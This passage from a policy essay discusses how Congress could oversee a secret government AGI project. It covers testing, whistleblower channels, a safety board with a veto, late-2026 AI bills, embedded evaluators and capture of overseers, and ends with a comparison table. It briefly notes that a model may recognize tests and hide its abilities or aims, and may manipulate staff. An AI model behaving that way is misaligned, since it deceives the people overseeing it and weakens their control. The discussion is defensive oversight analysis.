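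Independent testing could check the project's claims about what its models can do and whom they obey. The privacy board checked the NSA's claimed successes in a similar way, but only after Snowden's leak. But *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* warns that a model may recognize a test and hide its abilities or aims until it is over. A director could also give the testers an older model. And since the project might never release its best model, testing would have to happen before the project's own staff started using it.

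People inside the project would probably notice trouble first. *Safety Features* proposes a channel for dissent modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel outside the employee's chain of command would have to resolve the complaint, and a surrogate could argue it to keep the employee anonymous. Current law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove about a model that has not yet harmed anyone. *Safety Features* suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

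Forethought wants whistleblowers in national security agencies to be free to talk to Congress. Intelligence employees already have a legal route to the committees through their inspector general, but officials can obstruct it. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Any such channel also does little good once AI has replaced most of the people who might use it.

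Lying to Congress is already a crime, but the threat of prosecution seems to deter few officials. Richard Helms received a fine and a suspended sentence for his testimony about Chile, and nobody charged James Clapper. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute, and it answers to the same president as the witness. Prosecution is also the wrong response to an honest mistake like the NSA's account of its alert list.

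Penalizing the program instead of the official avoids both problems. In 2009 Judge Walton barred the NSA from searching phone records without his approval, and his order did not depend on whether anyone had lied. Congress could similarly suspend a project's permission to train larger models whenever an overseer found a serious error in what the project had reported, and restore it once the project had corrected the error. The project would then have a strong reason to check its statements, but also a reason to make fewer of them.

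### Making it harder to go along

An overseer who hears only from the project needs someone whose job is to argue against the project. The FISA court's amici seldom changed a result, and they had neither full access to documents nor a right to appeal. The ACLU, which could appeal, won its challenge to the phone-records program in an ordinary court. No court reviews AI development, but an official opponent could appear before whichever body had to approve the next model. That opponent would need to see everything the body saw and be able to appeal its decisions to a higher body.

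Congress also needs people who can tell whether a project's answers make sense. The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress technical advice until the office closed in 1995. Forethought suggests reviving it and bringing in experts through fellowships. The Center for American Progress proposes a joint select committee on AI, which could build the specialist expertise that the intelligence committees lack. A cheaper change would be to give each member of the House intelligence committee a cleared aide, as members of the Senate committee already have.

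Such people would be scarce. *Safety Features* says the project might employ many of the researchers who now work at AI companies, and warns that ordinary credentials in machine learning are a poor guide to who is qualified. It cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. Rotating the staff would make them harder to win over, but term limits on the intelligence committees forced members out just as they acquired expertise. This may matter less in AI, where knowledge dates quickly and a newcomer from a laboratory may know more than a veteran. The newcomer may also hope to return to the laboratory, which is a reason to bar staff from working for the project for some years after they leave.

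Recorded votes would settle who had agreed to what. The congressional leaders who met Cheney in March 2004 still dispute what was agreed because nobody asked them to vote. If members had to vote by name on each major step and write down their reasons, a director could no longer count silence as consent. Members might not refuse more often, though, because a legislator who fears blame for losing to China may find it harder to vote no on the record than to say nothing.

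Expiry dates have the best record of the remedies for overseers who go along. One helped end the bulk collection of phone records, and another let a minority of the Senate block the renewal of Section 702. But a transition clause let collection under Section 702 continue for months, and supporters of Section 702 now hope to renew it inside the defense bill. An AGI project could do a great deal in those months, so the law authorizing it should let it keep existing models secure after a lapse, and perhaps study their safety, but not train new ones. The safeguards should have no expiry date. Congress would also have to refuse the "no-year" money that Harris and Harris recommend, or the project could carry on without asking Congress for anything.

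Publication can also change votes, as it seems to have done when the House nearly stopped the phone program. But the government has missed its legal deadline for releasing the FISA court's March 2026 ruling. A stronger rule would let someone else decide on publication. An overseer could write an unclassified summary of each safety review, which would become public on a fixed date unless a committee voted to delay it. The summary could report the test results without explaining how to build the model.

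Requiring approval from several bodies helps only if each judges independently. The FISA court and Congress each relied on the other's approval of the phone-records program, whereas the two groups that blocked Section 702 in June 2026 decided independently. Congress could have technical experts decide whether a model is safe and a committee decide whether the project is gathering too much power, and bar each from treating the other's approval as evidence for its own.

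### A board that can refuse

*Safety Features* combines many of these ideas in one design. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to stop the project from training a larger model or using one for certain kinds of research. The paper models the selection of members on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the government's nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints up to five members to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must give that board access and respond to its recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AGI project would have to obey its board.

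The project would need the board's permission before training a model, refining it, letting staff use it, or giving it more access to data, computers or other systems. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. If nobody knew how to make the case, the project would have to wait. This is a good safeguard against acquiescence because the board could refuse without having to prove a danger. The paper predicts that pauses will be necessary, since researchers could not yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

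The board would also approve red lines on what authority AI systems could have in research, with stricter supervision as those systems sped up the work. Any technical employee could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior staff. A team separate from the people who wanted to proceed would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

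The board is most vulnerable to the president's power to fire its members. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a law protecting them from dismissal might not survive. When Trump removed three members of the privacy board, it lost its power to act, but the programs it reviewed continued. Congress could require a vote of a full board before the project trains new models, so that a president who emptied the board would also stop the training.

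*Safety Features* also confines the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves the concentration of power outside its scope. A model that reliably obeyed a president who was planning a coup could therefore pass every checkpoint. To address this gap, Forethought wants somebody to draft a plan for a government project now, because officials designing one in a crisis would probably use whatever plan existed. The plan would spread power through outside audits, expiry clauses, a governing board with members from several groups, and guarantees of access that kept any one company from controlling all the technology. Congress and the courts would also use AI more, so that they could keep up with what they oversee.

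Forethought is also interested in training government AI to follow the law, not just its instructions, and in limiting how much autonomous force one person can command. It notes that South Korean military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and warns that AI might not. But somebody has to tell the AI what the law is, and a model trained to accept John Yoo's legal opinions would have helped carry out Stellar Wind.

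### The three bills of late 2026

Congress has begun to consider binding rules for private AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by early December.

Of the three proposals, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to December 3, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Both rely on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even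 internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, also promises civil penalties for violations.

SAFE comes closest to regulating what may be the most important decision in an AGI project, whether to let AI take over the research. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models improved and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But apart from the emergency power to halt a model, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those rules would begin in mid-2028, by which time Aschenbrenner expects a government project to be under way.

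Probably none of the three would control such a project. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) concerns AI "in interstate and foreign commerce". Its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a frontier developer as an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company working on the project under contract would probably fit that definition, but a federal laboratory training a secret model for the government's own use might not. The sponsors of SAFE also describe it as a law for companies.

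Even a law that plainly covered the project would leave the veto with the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can fire. A secretary may stand up to a company but is unlikely to block the president's own project. A clause in the yearly defense or intelligence bill might suit a government project better because, as Forethought notes, Congress has to pass those bills. Supporters of Section 702 have noticed the same advantage.

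The regulator's capacity matters as much as its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that an approval requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's staff and tools. It adds that, with only about five leading companies, having the government do the testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors.

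### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have let outside evaluators in. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR and three other organizations, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

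OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organizations, so one might catch what another missed. Anthropic's gives one organization a wider view, which helps when the main worry is a problem nobody thought to ask about, because a fixed scope could miss it. Both companies chose their evaluators and could presumably end the arrangements. Outside audits may soon be harder to avoid, because a White House group called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

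In a classified project, the government could keep an evaluator's whole report secret instead of redacting small parts of it. It would also decide who got a security clearance, and an evaluator who published anyway could go to prison. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, who report mostly in confidence to a regulator. Evaluators in a secret project could similarly send full reports straight to every member of the responsible committees and publish a shorter version later. The law would have to guarantee their access and prevent the project from editing the full reports. The nuclear weapons board shows that outsiders can inspect secret sites under such a law. This would stop the project from evading the committees, but the committees could still read the reports and do nothing.

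### Theft, delay and capture

Every additional person who knows a secret might leak it or become a target for foreign spies. This is a serious objection to wider disclosure, because a rival that stole the project's best model would gain most of what the project's money had paid for. But overseers need only the model's test results, the orders people have given it and a list of who can use it, not a copy of the model. They can read these records in a secure room. Some test results would still be dangerous to share, such as details of how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but only a few trained staff need to see them. Excluding overseers also would not stop the project's own workers from leaking secrets, as Snowden showed.

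Vetoes also take time. If the board in *Safety Features* took a week over each of its four checkpoints, every new model would arrive four weeks later. At the tenfold pace Aschenbrenner expects, a four-week delay would equal about forty weeks of research at the old rate. Forethought writes that "Protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition", and prefers safeguards that slow the government little. Logging and full notice to the committees fit that description. *Safety Features* would require a supermajority only for decisions that are hard to reverse and a simple majority for the rest. The supermajority requirement could still lose the country its lead if the board blocked a step that was safe. The case for accepting that risk is that approving a dangerous step might be impossible to correct.

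New overseers can be captured too, and there are already signs of pressure on them. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had one of its offices receive informal reports from staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, which is supposed to be independent. Companies also try to shape the rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. A company may honestly think a weaker law is better, but legislators who rely on its experts will find it hard to tell whether it is acting on that belief or out of self-interest.

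Congress can make capture harder, though not impossible, by having different people appoint and pay the overseers, so that a project that wins over one has not won over the rest. If a board, an evaluator and a committee's own staff all see the same test results, it will also be easier to notice when one of them always sides with the project. This arrangement costs more and produces more disagreements, and it works only if someone in Congress wants to hear them.

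### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Failure addressed | Historical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to full committees | Evasion | Congress voted to limit CIA interrogations after wider briefings, but informed committees approved the phone program | Notices can be vague |
| Direct access to records and systems | Evasion | Senate staff learned about the interrogations from CIA files | The project may control the computers or leave some uses unlogged |
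| Independent testing | Evasion | The privacy board checked the NSA's claims, but only after a leak | Models may recognize tests |
| Protected channels for whistleblowers | Evasion | An official at first withheld the 2019 complaint from Congress | AI may replace the people who would complain |
| Penalties for false statements | Evasion | Helms received a light sentence, while Walton's limits on the NSA led it to review its system | The president's own department decides whom to prosecute |
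| Opposing counsel | Acquiescence | The ACLU won on appeal, while amici seldom changed a result | Decision-makers can keep counsel out or uninformed |
| Rotating, technically trained staff | Acquiescence | Term limits cost the intelligence committees expertise | Experts are scarce and may want jobs at the project |
| Recorded votes | Acquiescence | Leaders still dispute what they agreed to in March 2004 | Fear of blame may favor a yes |
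| Expiry dates | Acquiescence | One helped end the bulk collection of phone records | Transition clauses, must-pass bills and multiyear money |
| Forced publication | Acquiescence | The House nearly stopped the phone program once it was public | The government can ignore the deadline |
| Approval by bodies with different interests | Acquiescence | Two factions blocked Section 702 in 2026 | Each body may defer to the other |
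| Expert board with a veto | Both | The nuclear weapons board has access but no veto | A president may fire its members |
| Embedded evaluators | Mainly evasion | None yet for a secret AI project | The government could classify their reports |
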